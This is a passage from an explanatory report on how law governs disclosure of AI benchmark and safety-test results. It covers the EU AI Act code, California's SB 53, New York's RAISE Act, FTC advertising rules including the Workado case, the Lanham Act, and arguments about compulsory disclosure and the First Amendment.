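| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None specific |

The EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers how they tested the model and the results. The AI Office can ask for this documentation, but the public can't. Signing the voluntary code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce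 serious risks.

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger companies release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

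A company covered by SB 53 could face a penalty under the law if it falsely announced that its model could not help with a biological weapon. The law would probably not apply if the company inflated the model's score on a mathematics competition, because the score isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's approach closely. Illinois has also taken up frontier-model safety in SB 315. Some benchmarks matter for both marketing and safety. A high score on a cybersecurity test, for example, can attract security companies as customers and also concern regulators. A developer could meet California's requirements with a summary of such a test without disclosing the harness or the number of attempts.

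### Advertising law

US advertising law covers claims about what AI models can do, though it doesn't mention AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A 1984 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to particular evidence, as in "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that much evidence. "Our smartest model yet" is probably too vague to need support, but "74.9% on SWE-bench Verified" is an objective claim.

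The closest FTC case concerns Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than guessing. Workado claimed it had developed the tool on a wide range of writing, but according to the FTC it worked effectively only on academic text. The settlement bars the company from making such accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

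The fault in Workado's claim resembles the gap between o3's December scores and the version sold in April. A company can get a real result under one set of conditions and then sell the product to customers who will use it under others. If OpenAI had advertised the April version with the December version's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the FTC could have asked what a reasonable buyer would take the number to mean.

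Most misleading charts would be harder cases for the FTC. xAI labelled Grok 3's score with the voting method it used, and the bars may all have been accurate. The FTC would have to argue that leaving out o3-mini's equivalent score misled reasonable customers about something that affected their choice. xAI could answer that buyers of AI models know that scores depend on the method, and the fierce argument on X within days of the launch would partly support that answer.

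A rival may have a stronger incentive to sue than the FTC does. The Lanham Act, a federal trademark law, lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. When an advertisement claims that tests prove something, the rival can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. But AI companies all publish benchmark charts, so a company that sued would have to defend its own.

Advertising law is also limited as a route to disclosure because it requires a company to have evidence but doesn't generally require the company to publish it. A developer could keep every transcript and per-problem result in a private archive, ready for an investigator, and give customers only a chart.

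### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The FrontierMath case is one of the better arguments for a legal duty. Epoch AI wanted to name its funder, OpenAI, but had signed a contract that prevented it from doing so. A voluntary standard wouldn't have released Epoch AI from that contract. A law requiring testers to disclose who funded a benchmark and who can see the answers would have overridden the secrecy clause, and OpenAI would have known this before it signed.

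A legal duty would also help companies that want to disclose more but fear being the only ones to do so. A developer that publishes all its failures gives its rivals material for advertisements, while the rivals' own failures stay hidden. Requiring every developer to publish would remove that disadvantage. McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries in which companies concealed or manipulated test evidence, as with Volkswagen's diesel emissions and the drug Vioxx. These cases are strong precedents for safety tests but weaker ones for a mathematics score, where the usual harm is that a customer buys the wrong model.

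The most serious argument against a law is that testing changes faster than legislation. A statute drafted in 2023 might well have required companies to disclose the temperature setting but not reasoning effort, which now matters much more for some models. It could also have required "the prompt" but not whether the harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves, which is the more important detail. A regulator could update the list of required fields more easily than a legislature could, but companies would then have to follow changing rules, which would be hardest for small developers. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt them.

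Companies might also respond by publishing fewer scores. If a score requires a page of disclosures and a claim like "our smartest model yet" requires none, some marketing departments will use the claim instead, leaving readers without even a flawed number. The most burdensome duties, such as publishing every transcript, would discourage companies from publishing scores the most. A duty to state the model version, the harness and the number of attempts would discourage them much less, because the tester already has that information.

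In the United States, a disclosure law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient with laws that require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information. They have been less lenient with laws that require companies to explain their views. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content were probably unconstitutional. A statement such as "We made three attempts per problem" looks much more like factual information than an explanation of a company's views, so a narrow rule attached to advertised scores would be easier to defend than a general duty to explain how capable a model is.
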